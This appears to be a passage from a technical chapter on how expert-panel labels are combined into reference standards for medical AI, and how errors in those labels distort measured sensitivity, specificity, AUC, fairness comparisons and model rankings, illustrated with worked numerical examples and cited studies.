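Three experts may answer yes, yes and no about the same image, but most accuracy calculations need a single label. Research teams combine the answers in different ways. In 33% of the 318 panel studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the experts judged each patient separately and the researchers then applied a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. In 27%, the experts discussed every case from the start. In 11%, they judged separately and discussed only the disagreements, and in 8% another expert settled the disagreements. The method was unclear in the other 21%. Panels whose members judged separately often had only two members, and the papers did not explain what happened when the two disagreed.

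### What voting gains

Suppose three experts each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 and make their errors independently. A majority vote labels a diseased patient correctly if all three experts find the disease (probability 0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two do (probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). Its sensitivity is therefore 0.896, and the same calculation for healthy patients gives a specificity of 0.972.

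The alternative rule "positive if any expert says so" misses the disease only when all three experts miss it, so its sensitivity is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. But it labels a healthy patient correctly only if all three experts do, so its specificity is 0.9³ = 0.729. For 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the results are:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased patients labelled negative | Healthy patients labelled positive |
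| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert | 0.800 | 0.900 | 20 | 90 |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 0.972 | 10 | 25 |
| Positive if any of three | 0.992 | 0.729 | 1 | 244 |

Under the "any positive" rule, 71% of the positive labels would be wrong. Adding experts makes this worse, just as adding tests does for a composite reference standard. With five experts, specificity falls to 0.59.

If two experts label every patient and a third, equally good expert settles their disagreements, the labels are the same as in a majority vote of all three, because a third vote changes nothing when the first two agree. The first two would disagree on 194 of the 1,000 patients, so the team would need 2,194 readings instead of 3,000. A more skilled third expert improves the labels, but only for the disputed patients. Even if the third expert were never wrong, the labels would still be wrong for the 4% of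 diseased patients whom the first two both missed and the 1% of healthy patients whom they both called positive.

The third expert can therefore help by checking some of the agreed cases too. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* labeled each heart tracing by the majority view of five emergency physicians. A cardiologist settled the tracings without a majority and rechecked a random sample of those the majority had called negative. Also rechecking a sample of the positives would have tested for false positives.

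### Shared blind spots

These gains depend on the experts making different mistakes. Suppose instead that 15% of diseased patients have images that show no trace of disease, that 5% of healthy patients have a harmless feature that every expert mistakes for disease, and that the experts make independent errors on all other patients, at rates that keep each expert's overall sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90.

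A majority vote now has a sensitivity of 0.842 and a specificity of 0.942. It mislabels 68 of the 1,000 patients, compared with 36 when all errors were independent and 110 for one expert. The "any positive" rule reaches a sensitivity of only 0.850, and adding more experts could not raise it. These experts would also look more reliable, because any two of them would agree on 91% of the diseased patients, compared with 68% for two experts with independent errors.

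*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) found a similar limit in a computer simulation. Simulated panels of 2, 3 or 10 experts judged each patient from the results of four imperfect tests, and their labels served as the reference for measuring the accuracy of a further test. On average, larger panels did not bring the measured accuracy closer to the truth, presumably because all the experts saw the same four results. Making those four tests more accurate did help. When the further test's true sensitivity was 80%, its measured sensitivity ranged from 48.5% to 73.4% if the panel's tests each had 70% sensitivity and specificity, and from 60.1% to 77.4% if they each had 80%. Paying for a better scan for some patients is therefore probably more useful than adding a fourth expert.

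### Discussion, and who dominates it

Majority voting can't recover a finding that two of three experts overlooked. In a discussion, the expert who saw it can point it out, but the most senior or most talkative person may decide the answer. If two members of a panel always defer to the third, the panel's labels are no more accurate than the third member's alone, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

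A panel that records only its final answer also hides this problem. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five specialists discussed each of 110 images until they were unanimous. The researchers did not keep the individual ratings, so they could not calculate agreement. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of AI that reads head CT scans for signs of stroke, the researchers could not calculate agreement either, because the dataset kept only the radiologists' consensus label. They had to assume a sensitivity and specificity for that consensus to estimate how label errors might have affected the results.

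Both teams could have avoided this by having every expert record an answer before the discussion. Anonymous discussion in rounds is a further safeguard. Each expert labels the case alone, then sees the others' answers and comments without their names, and answers again. Busy clinicians can do this online at different times. Anonymity hides seniority, but an expert can still give way because the other two agree or because somebody argues well for the wrong answer.

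### Google's experiment with two panels

The Google Health study *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on 1,100 chest X-rays, enriched for six findings, from five hospitals in India. Nine radiologists formed two separate groups. For each X-ray, three members of each group first labelled the image independently, then discussed their disagreements anonymously for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any that remained.

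The team had no CT scans or later outcomes with which to check the labels. Instead, it measured how closely the two panels' labels matched, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement:

| Finding | One radiologist from each group | Majority votes | Any positive | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
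| Lung oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority votes agreed better than individual radiologists did on every finding, but no method was best for all six. Differences as small as 0.62 versus 0.61 mean little in a dataset of this size.

The "any positive" rule suited fractures because radiologists disagreed about them mainly through oversight. A broken rib is easy to miss but hard to dispute once someone points it out. The researchers traced one panel's discussions in detail, and that panel ended up labelling every disputed fracture "present". The rule suits any finding that experts often miss but rarely report falsely. If each radiologist found 60% of fractures and reported a false one in 0.5% of other patients, a majority vote would mislabel 35 of 1,000 patients,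 100 of whom had fractures. "Any positive" would mislabel 20. The rule also requires no discussion, and the two panels agreed about as well under it (0.75) as after discussion (0.74).

The radiologists could all see the same faint markings of oedema, which is fluid in the lungs, but they disagreed about how much was enough to count. The team had expected this and asked only about oedema that was at least moderate, yet agreement between individuals was still 0.23. A vote among three people roughly applies the middle of their thresholds, which differs from panel to panel. Discussion raised alpha to 0.44, which was the largest gain for any finding but still left agreement low. Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on a clear threshold in advance and then using panel consensus. A threshold already exists for an enlarged heart. In one case, the majority had answered "absent" until the dissenting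 radiologist convinced them by measuring the heart's width against that of the chest.

Nodules are hard to label on an X-ray because they are easy to miss, a faint spot may not be real, and a real one may be something else. Discussion lowered agreement on nodules from 0.37 to 0.33, partly because one panel more often answered "hedge", the option for uncertainty, and the analysis counted every hedge as "present". A CT scan could settle many of these cases, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that such findings may need another kind of imaging.

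Two rounds of discussion resolved 88% of disagreements within each panel, but the two panels still differed from each other. On one X-ray shown in the paper, with a possible collapsed lung, one panel decided the condition was present and the other decided it was absent. After discussion, the second panel also reported 50 to 66 more positives than the first for each of opacity, oedema and nodules. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel of qualified radiologists would have given the same answer.

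Later work supports that caution. In a 2026 study, the measured accuracy of a breast pathology AI depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel (cited in Olayinka, 2026, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*).

### Weighting experts by estimated skill

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each expert's error rates and the true labels together, without any case whose diagnosis is known. It works in a loop:

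1. Give each case a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the probabilities in place of the labels, until the numbers stop changing.

The probability in step 3 comes from Bayes' theorem:

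P = π × L₁ / (π × L₁ + (1 − π) × L₀)

Here π is the prevalence and L₁ is the chance of getting this set of answers from a diseased patient. L₁ is the product of the sensitivity for each expert who said yes and (1 − sensitivity) for each who said no. L₀ is the chance of the same answers from a healthy patient. It is the product of (1 − specificity) for each expert who said yes and the specificity for each who said no.

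Suppose experts A, B and C label 200 images:

| A | B | C | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 45 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 21 |
| Yes | No | No | 13 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| No | Yes | No | 21 |
| No | No | Yes | 21 |
| No | No | No | 45 |

The majority calls 100 images positive. A called 87 of them positive, and B and C called 79 each, so their first estimated sensitivities are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79. The counts for the negative images match these, so the specificities are the same. For the 13 images that only A called positive, L₁ is 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038 and L₀ is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. The prevalence is 0.5, so P is 0.32. In the next pass, each of these images counts as 0.32 of a positive case and 0.68 of a negative one.

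As the loop repeats, A's estimated accuracy settles at 90% and that of B and C at 70%. The probability for these 13 images passes 0.5 on the seventh pass and settles at 0.62. The final labels agree with A rather than with B and C on 26 images, which are these 13 and the 13 that only A called negative. If the estimates are right, the majority vote would mislabel about 26 of the 200 images and the model about 20.

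The model can rank the experts without the true labels because A agreed with each colleague on 66% of images, while B and C agreed with each other on only 58%. If the experts err independently, the best explanation is that A is right more often. But if B and C trained together and made the same mistakes, they would agree with each other more often, and the model would raise their weights and lower A's, even if A was right. Dawid–Skene labels can therefore be worse than a majority vote when experts make the same mistakes. The estimates are also unstable for an expert who has labelled only a few positive cases.

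NuCLS, a collection of cell nuclei that pathologists annotated on breast cancer slides, includes some labels inferred by a procedure like Dawid and Skene's. Olayinka similarly stresses that nobody has independently verified these inferred labels. The procedure's estimates are still useful for quality control. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which models annotators in a similar way to evaluate AI systems, uses such estimates to find strict or lenient annotators and to identify ambiguous items, which can guide the collection of further labels.

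### Outlines of lesions and organs

*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes several ways to combine experts' outlines pixel by pixel. Suppose three doctors outline a tumour as 80, 100 and 130 pixels, each outline lying inside the next. The combined label could be the 130 pixels that at least one doctor marked, the 100 that at least two marked, or the 80 that all three marked. A team can also average the outlines into a probability map, in which the inner 80 pixels have a value of 1, the next 20 have 0.67 and the outer 30 have 0.33. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to this map gives the majority outline again. But outlining is expensive, so developers often test an AI against a single person's outline.

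STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation), which Warfield, Zou and Wells published in 2004, applies the Dawid–Skene idea to outlines. It treats each pixel as a case that every expert has labelled "inside" or "outside". It jointly estimates the probability that each pixel is truly inside and each expert's sensitivity and specificity, giving more weight to experts who seem more accurate. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) lists several variants, including one that estimates each annotator's bias and variance instead, and a simpler method that maximises agreement between annotators.

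STAPLE's weights depend on how much background the image includes. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and a doctor marks all of them plus 30 outside it, the doctor's specificity is 99.7% in an image of 10,000 pixels, but 70% if the team crops the image to 200 pixels around the tumour. Teams should therefore fix the crop in advance and report it. Like Dawid and Skene's method, STAPLE can't detect a habit that all the experts share, such as drawing a generous margin.

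### Soft labels

Every method described so far chooses one answer, so a 2–1 vote looks the same as a 3–0 vote. A soft label keeps the difference by recording a probability, such as 0.67 for the 2–1 vote, or the full distribution of the experts' answers.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) shows how much information can be lost when expert opinions are combined into a single label. The study examined AI that sorts photographs of skin problems into 419 conditions. Six dermatologists each listed the conditions they thought possible for each case, from most to least likely. Earlier work had turned these lists into one label by giving each condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and choosing the condition with the highest total.

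In one case, five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. If tied conditions each get the full points for their rank, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The single label would then be haemangioma, so an AI that never mentioned melanoma could be marked correct.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the six lists as a sample of opinion. Each of their two statistical models generates many sets of probabilities for the conditions that are consistent with the lists. An AI's score on a case is the share of these sets in which its top three suggestions include the most probable condition. For the case above, an AI whose suggestions omitted melanoma scored 0.70 under one model and 0.52 under the other, while an AI that included both conditions scored 1 and 0.99.

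The leading condition was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. An AI's top-three accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible labels the evaluation used, enough to change which of two similar models looks better. Using single labels also typically overstated accuracy. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had no clear risk level.

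The team informally discussed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to labelling mistakes. If they are right, more labellers would not have settled those cases.

The method has a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. The data cannot determine its value, so Stutz and colleagues report results across a range of values. At complete trust, the method gives the ordinary single label. It also assumes that the dermatologists' opinions are independent. A soft label measures how much experts disagree, not the chance that the patient has the disease. If all six had missed the melanoma, the soft label would have given a high probability to a wrong diagnosis.

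This kind of analysis requires a dataset that stores each expert's answer separately. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN, a public collection of photographs that patients took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had judged 318 of the cases gradable. Because of how the public release stores the labels, the researchers had to reconstruct each dermatologist's list, and they evaluated only 78 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the 240 excluded cases, so the storage format changed the difficulty of the test.

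### When panels must answer yes or no

Expert panels usually have to classify each patient as having the disease or not, even when the evidence is unclear. Jenniskens and colleagues (2019), in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias*, simulated such panels, varying the number and quality of the tests available to them, the prevalence of the disease, and the true accuracy of the index test. When disease status was uncertain, forcing a yes-or-no answer tended to distort the measured accuracy, and the size and direction of the error depended on all of these factors.

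A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a panel is sure that 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease and that 700 do not, and is right about all of them. The other 100 have unclear results, and 60 of them have the disease. An AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for the clear patients and 70% for the unclear ones. Its measured accuracy depends on how evaluators treat the 100:

| Treatment of the 100 unclear patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
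| --- | --- | --- |
| True disease status | 85.4% | 88.9% |
| All labelled positive | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| All labelled negative | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Left out | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Each counted as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative | 81.7% | 87.6% |

Leaving out the unclear patients makes the AI look better than it is on both measures. Using probabilities gives the sensitivity closest to the truth, but still makes both measures too low because it treats patients the AI flagged and those it cleared as equally likely to have the disease, although the AI is right more often than not. Jenniskens and colleagues don't claim that probabilities reduce the bias, and call for studies with real panels to find out.

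When evaluators convert a panel's probabilities to yes-or-no labels, the cut-off they choose strongly affects measured accuracy. In the 2025 simulation, a cut-off of 20% gave much larger errors in measured sensitivity than a cut-off of 50% or 80%. A low cut-off labels many healthy patients as positive, so when an accurate test gives them a negative result, the evaluation counts it as a missed case.

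Some datasets now keep unclear cases as they are. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, two oncologists each labelled 50 lung cancer cases and could answer "Insufficient Information". The researchers kept the disagreements as data and did not seek a consensus. That suits a study of how experts differ, but a dataset for measuring accuracy also needs rules for scoring such cases:

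- Before any discussion, each expert answers yes, no or can't tell, and gives a probability. The team keeps these answers permanently, alongside the final label.
- The team defines "indeterminate" before anyone runs the AI. For example, a case might qualify if the panel's average probability is still between 20% and 80% after two rounds of discussion.
- Indeterminate cases stay in the dataset, with a tag for the reason. If a scan or follow-up could settle a case, the team should get it. If the experts are using different definitions, the team should correct the instructions and ask them again.
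- Evaluators report how many cases are indeterminate and how far they could move the result. In the example above, sensitivity would be 92.1% if the AI were right about all 100 unclear patients and 73.2% if it were wrong about all of them. Specificity would be 90.6% or 83.6%.

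## How errors in the reference standard change measured accuracy

Some labels in a dataset will be wrong, however carefully a team combines its experts' opinions. Their effect on an AI's score depends on how common the disease is and whether the AI is wrong about the same patients. Either factor can change the score by tens of percentage points.

Most of the calculations below use an example dataset of 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, slightly worse than the figures calculated earlier for a majority vote of three experts.

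### Independent errors

The simplest assumption is conditional independence. Among patients who have the disease, the AI is no more likely to miss those whom the reference missed than any others. The same holds for false alarms among healthy patients. The 10,000 patients then fall into four groups (the halves appear because these are averages):

| True state | Label | Patients | AI positive | AI negative |
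| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | Positive | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Diseased | Negative | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Healthy | Positive | 450 | 22.5 | 427.5 |
| Healthy | Negative | 8,550 | 427.5 | 8,122.5 |

Evaluators can't see the first column. Of the 1,350 patients labeled positive, the AI flags 855 + 22.5 = 877.5, so evaluators report a sensitivity of 65.0%, although the AI finds 95% of diseased patients. Of the 8,650 patients labeled negative, the AI clears 5 + 8,122.5 = 8,127.5, so they report a specificity of 94.0%. Of the 472.5 misses they count, 427.5 are healthy patients whom the AI correctly cleared.

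For the general formulas, let π be the prevalence, Se and Sp the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R those of the reference standard:

Observed sensitivity = [π × Se × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − Sp_R)] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R)]

Observed specificity = [(1 − π) × Sp × Sp_R + π × (1 − Se) × (1 − Se_R)] / [(1 − π) × Sp_R + π × (1 − Se_R)]

The denominator of the first formula is the share of all patients with a positive label. It adds the diseased patients labeled positive (π × Se_R, here 0.09) to the healthy patients labeled positive by mistake ((1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R), here 0.045), which gives 0.135. The numerator is the part of each group that the AI also calls positive, which is 95% of the diseased patients and 5% of the healthy ones. That gives 0.0855 + 0.00225 = 0.08775, and 0.08775 / 0.135 is 65.0%. The second formula does the same for negative labels.

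A shorter version makes the direction of the error easier to see. If V is the share of positive labels that are correct, then:

Observed sensitivity = V × Se + (1 − V) × (1 − Sp)

In the example, V is 900 of 1,350, or two-thirds, and the measured sensitivity is a weighted average of 95% and 5%. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so independent label errors never raise the measured sensitivity of an AI that does better than guessing. The same argument applies to specificity.

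It also follows that only false positive labels lower measured sensitivity, and only false negative labels lower measured specificity. If the reference in the example still missed 10% of patients with the disease but never labelled a healthy patient positive, the AI's measured sensitivity would equal its true value, 95.0%. If the reference identified every patient with the disease but kept its 5% false positive rate, measured sensitivity would be 67.1%. Nearly all of the drop in measured sensitivity therefore comes from the 450 healthy patients labelled positive.

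Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated a test paired with a more accurate, a less accurate and an equally accurate reference, all at 30% prevalence. When the test and reference made errors independently, the uncorrected sensitivity was more than 10 percentage points too low in all three cases. If the reference's error rates are known, evaluators can invert the formulas to calculate the test's true accuracy, as the next section explains.

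### The effect of prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence when every label is right. With imperfect labels they do, because prevalence changes the share of positive labels that are correct. Here are the same AI and the same reference in datasets with different amounts of disease:

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are correct | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
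| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15.4% | 18.8% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 88.5% | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 51.2% |

Raising prevalence from 10% to 50% increases measured sensitivity by 25 points and lowers measured specificity by almost 8, although neither the AI nor the labellers have changed. A developer who enriches a dataset to half positive cases could correctly calculate a sensitivity of 90.3%, while a hospital that tests the same product on its ordinary patients could correctly calculate 65.0%.

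The effect of enrichment on measured accuracy depends on how the team selects patients. The table assumes that the extra patients truly have the disease, for example because the team recruited them through a specialist clinic. If the team instead labels all 10,000 patients, then keeps everyone labeled positive and a random sample of those labeled negative, the share of wrong labels in each group stays the same, so measured sensitivity and specificity remain 65.0% and 94.0%. Choosing cases by a provisional sign of disease gives results somewhere in between.

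Researchers sometimes use the area under the curve (AUC) to avoid the problem, because it does not depend on prevalence. That is true only if the labels are right. With independent label errors,

Observed AUC = 0.5 + (AUC − 0.5) × (V + W − 1)

where W is the share of negative labels that are correct. In the example, a true AUC of 0.95 would come out as about 0.80 at 10% prevalence and 0.88 at 50%.

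### A simulation of labels made by language models

Hospitals can use a large language model to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues at Emory University, 2025) simulated how errors in such labels affect an evaluation. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. They varied the language model's sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%, then scored simulated diagnostic models against the resulting labels.

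Readers may copy an error in the abstract, which links an observed sensitivity of about 53%, for a perfect diagnostic model at 10% prevalence, to labels with 95% specificity. The correct specificity is 90%, the figure in the paper's results section. Among 10,000 patients, 9,000 are healthy, and labels with 90% specificity wrongly mark 900 of them as positive. A perfect model therefore matches 1,000 of 1,900 positive labels, or 52.6%. At 95% specificity, the labels wrongly mark 450 healthy patients as positive, and the model matches 1,000 of 1,450, or 69.0%.

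At 90% prevalence the pattern reverses, and the sensitivity of the labels matters most. If the labels miss 10% of diseased cases, a perfect model's observed specificity falls to about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore advise adjusting the language model's instructions to the prevalence and prioritizing specificity when the finding is rare. This advice is sensible and applies equally to human labellers.

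The simulation covers only extraction errors, because it assumes that the reports the language model reads describe the patient's true state. Real reports also contain radiologists' mistakes. There is no obvious reason for the language model to misread reports more often for patients whose images confuse the AI, but a radiologist may well overlook the same faint nodule that the AI misses.

### Shared errors

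Suppose every error rate in the 10,000-case example stays the same, but the AI and the reference err on the same patients as often as the numbers allow. The 50 diseased patients the AI misses are then all among the 100 the reference missed, and the AI's 450 false alarms are exactly the 450 healthy patients with a positive label.

The AI is then positive for all 1,350 patients with a positive label, so measured sensitivity is 100%. It is negative for 8,600 of the 8,650 patients with a negative label, so measured specificity is 99.4%. All 500 of its real errors count as correct. The only results counted as errors are its correct positives for 50 diseased patients whom the reference labeled negative.

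Other degrees of overlap give results in between:

| How the errors overlap | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never on the same patient | 63.0% | 93.6% |
| Independent | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| Half of the AI's false alarms are on healthy patients with a positive label; misses independent | 80.0% | 96.3% |
| As much overlap as possible | 100% | 99.4% |

The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 95% in every row. In the third row, measured sensitivity is too low and measured specificity is too high, so a single study can underestimate one and overestimate the other. When the AI's errors are independent of those in the reference standard, the scores in this example are near the bottom of the range, so any substantial dependence could only raise them.

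In the formulas, dependence adds a single term to both numerators:

π × c_D + (1 − π) × c_H

Here c_D is the share of diseased patients for whom the AI and the reference are both correct, minus the share expected if their errors were independent, and c_H is the same difference for healthy patients. When the errors overlap as much as possible, c_D is 0.045 and c_H is 0.0475, which makes the term 0.04725. Adding this to the 0.08775 above gives 0.135, which equals the denominator, so the result is 100%.

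Chavoshi and colleagues calculated the same kind of best and worst cases. For an AI that is 95% sensitive and specific at 10% prevalence, the gap was widest when the labels had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with measured sensitivity ranging from 63.0% to 100%, as in the table. Once label specificity fell below 95%, measured sensitivity stayed below its true value even when the errors overlapped completely, because the labels had more false positives than the AI. In 5,000 random trials for each setting, the scores were usually too low, which is expected because the trials drew the AI's errors and the label errors independently.

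A hypothetical example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows that moderate dependence between the errors of the test and the reference is enough to reverse the bias. The prevalence is 20%, and the reference detects half of the cases and has no false positives. The test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If the errors are independent, its measured sensitivity is 80% and its measured specificity is 82.2%. If the test and reference results have a correlation of 0.4 in diseased patients, measured sensitivity rises to 96.0% and measured specificity to 84.0%.

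### Why the direction of the bias is usually unknown

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* states that errors in the reference standard commonly make accuracy look too low when they are independent of the classifier's errors, and can make it look too high when the two are fairly strongly correlated. It adds that independence often cannot be assumed when the classifier and the reference draw on the same phenomenon. An ordinary accuracy study does not contain the information needed to tell which case applies.

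A two-by-two table comparing an AI with an imperfect reference standard doesn't contain enough information to determine the AI's accuracy. A table of 10,000 patients has four cells, but they must add up to 10,000, so it supplies only three independent numbers. Seven quantities are unknown: the prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity of the AI, the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and two terms for the dependence between their errors, one among patients with the disease and one among patients without it. If earlier research supplies the reference's error rates, five unknowns remain. Assuming that the errors are independent removes two more and makes the problem solvable, but the table can't confirm that assumption, however many patients it covers.

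The same problem kept Alkhattab and Bokhary from saying whether the published scores of real dental AI products are too high or too low.

Two Technical University of Denmark studies of machine-made labels found that label errors can bias measured accuracy upward or downward in real data. Both used the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap and is 1 when they match exactly.

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) used CSpineSeg, a public collection of 1,255 MRI scans of the neck. Experts outlined the vertebrae and discs on about 40% of the scans, and software trained on those outlines labelled the rest. The study imitated this software with a model trained only on expert outlines. It then scored another AI's predictions on 76 test scans against both the expert outlines and the imitation model's outlines. The AI scored 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against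 the model. Both models had learned in part from the same expert outlines, so they resembled each other more than either resembled the experts. Validating an AI on the machine-labelled part of such a collection will therefore tend to overstate its agreement with experts.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast MRI scans with two sets of tumour outlines, one from experts and one from software trained on a different dataset. The AI being tested averaged a score of 0.745 against the expert outlines and 0.718 against the software's outlines, so the software's outlines made it look slightly worse.

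Even without a better reference, a team can judge whether measured accuracy is more likely to be too high or too low. The AI and the reference labels are likely to share errors if the labellers read the same image as the AI, if the AI learned from labels by the same people or software, or if some patients are hard for any method. In the comparison of chest CT with a single PCR test for COVID-19 mentioned earlier, CT had a measured sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 25%, as Pavlou and colleagues report. The study's investigators warned that the specificity might be too low, because PCR missed some infections, and the sensitivity too high. This would happen to the sensitivity if early infections tended to escape both tests, because sensitivity was calculated only among patients with a positive PCR.

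### Label errors and apparent unfairness

Evaluators often compare an AI's accuracy between groups of patients to check that it works equally well for all of them. Label errors can distort this comparison even when the labellers are equally good in every group. If 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients have the disease, the AI and reference in the main example give a measured sensitivity of 65.0% for the young and 84.7% for the old, even though the AI's true sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups.

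The underdiagnosis described earlier can also hide a difference in the AI's sensitivity between groups. Suppose two groups each include 1,000 diseased patients. In group A, all the labels are correct, and the AI detects 900 of the 1,000. In group B, doctors missed 300 of the diseased patients, and the AI, which was trained on records with similar omissions, detects 630 of the other 700 and none of the 300. Measured sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but true sensitivity in group B is 63%.

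The same faulty labels can make a fair AI look unfair. Suppose the AI detects 90% of the disease in both groups and has a true specificity of 95%. It flags 270 of the 300 patients in group B whose disease the doctors overlooked, and evaluators count those 270 as false alarms. Measured specificity is then 95.0% in group A and 92.3% in group B, so the AI seems to flag healthy patients in group B more often than it does.

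In the breast MRI study, faulty labels exaggerated a real gap in accuracy between age groups. Parikh and colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of patients from three age groups. Measured against the expert outlines, it scored 0.040 lower for women of 40 and under than for women of 55 and over. Measured against the machine outlines, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger. The machine outlines were worse for younger women, matching the experts' outlines well only about 70% as often as for older women. When the researchers also trained a model on the machine outlines, the gap measured against the expert outlines grew to 0.066.

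Chest X-rays are a less certain example. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) checked labels that the CheXpert software had extracted from reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. A model that classified all these patients correctly would therefore match only about 64% of the labels. Label quality did not differ significantly between sexes or ethnic groups, but it was worst for patients aged 80 and over and best for those aged 18 to 40. The models' scores were also much worse in older patients.

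Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels may explain part of that gap. They can't say how much, because older patients often have several illnesses, which makes labelling and diagnosis harder. The radiologist also read only the reports, so any mistakes in them remain in the comparison. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) raises a similar objection to a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found that chest X-ray models underdiagnose some groups of patients. It argues that nobody can separate bias in the model from bias in the data when the labels are this noisy and some subgroups have few patients, but it does not claim that the models are fair.

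In the neck MRI study, the choice of reference standard changed which group differences were statistically significant. Juni and colleagues ran 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age. None reached significance against the expert outlines, but 11 did against the machine outlines, all of them comparisons by age. Yet the age gap was smaller against the machine outlines, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7 on a 100-point scale. They attribute this to scores varying much less against the machine outlines (a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of 5.8), so that even a trivial difference could reach significance.

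That explanation is only partly convincing. The gap shrank by about as much as the variation did, which alone should have left the test's result roughly unchanged. The main age comparison also had a p-value of about 0.03 against the expert outlines before correction for 63 tests, so it was never far from significance. Evaluators should still report the size of a gap as well as its significance, and say where the labels came from.

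### When label errors reverse a ranking

Hospitals and developers often care less about an AI's exact accuracy than about which of two products is better. If label errors are independent of the models' errors, they affect both products almost equally. They pull every model's observed AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so differences shrink but the order stays the same, apart from chance. The sum of sensitivity and specificity moves towards 1 in the same way.

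Measured sensitivity alone can rank two AIs in the wrong order. In the 10,000-case example, a second AI with a true sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 85% is worse than the first on both measures. Its measured sensitivity is nevertheless higher, at 67.0% against 65.0%, because some of its extra false alarms are on healthy patients wrongly labeled positive, and these count as correct detections. Its measured specificity is only 84.1%, so a reader who checks both figures will not be misled.

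Shared errors can mislead even a careful reader. Imagine a third AI that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific and has learned from labels like those in the test set, so that its errors overlap with theirs as far as possible:

| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Observed sensitivity | Observed specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AI, independent errors | 95% | 95% | 65.0% | 94.0% |
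| Third AI, shared errors | 90% | 90% | 100% | 94.8% |

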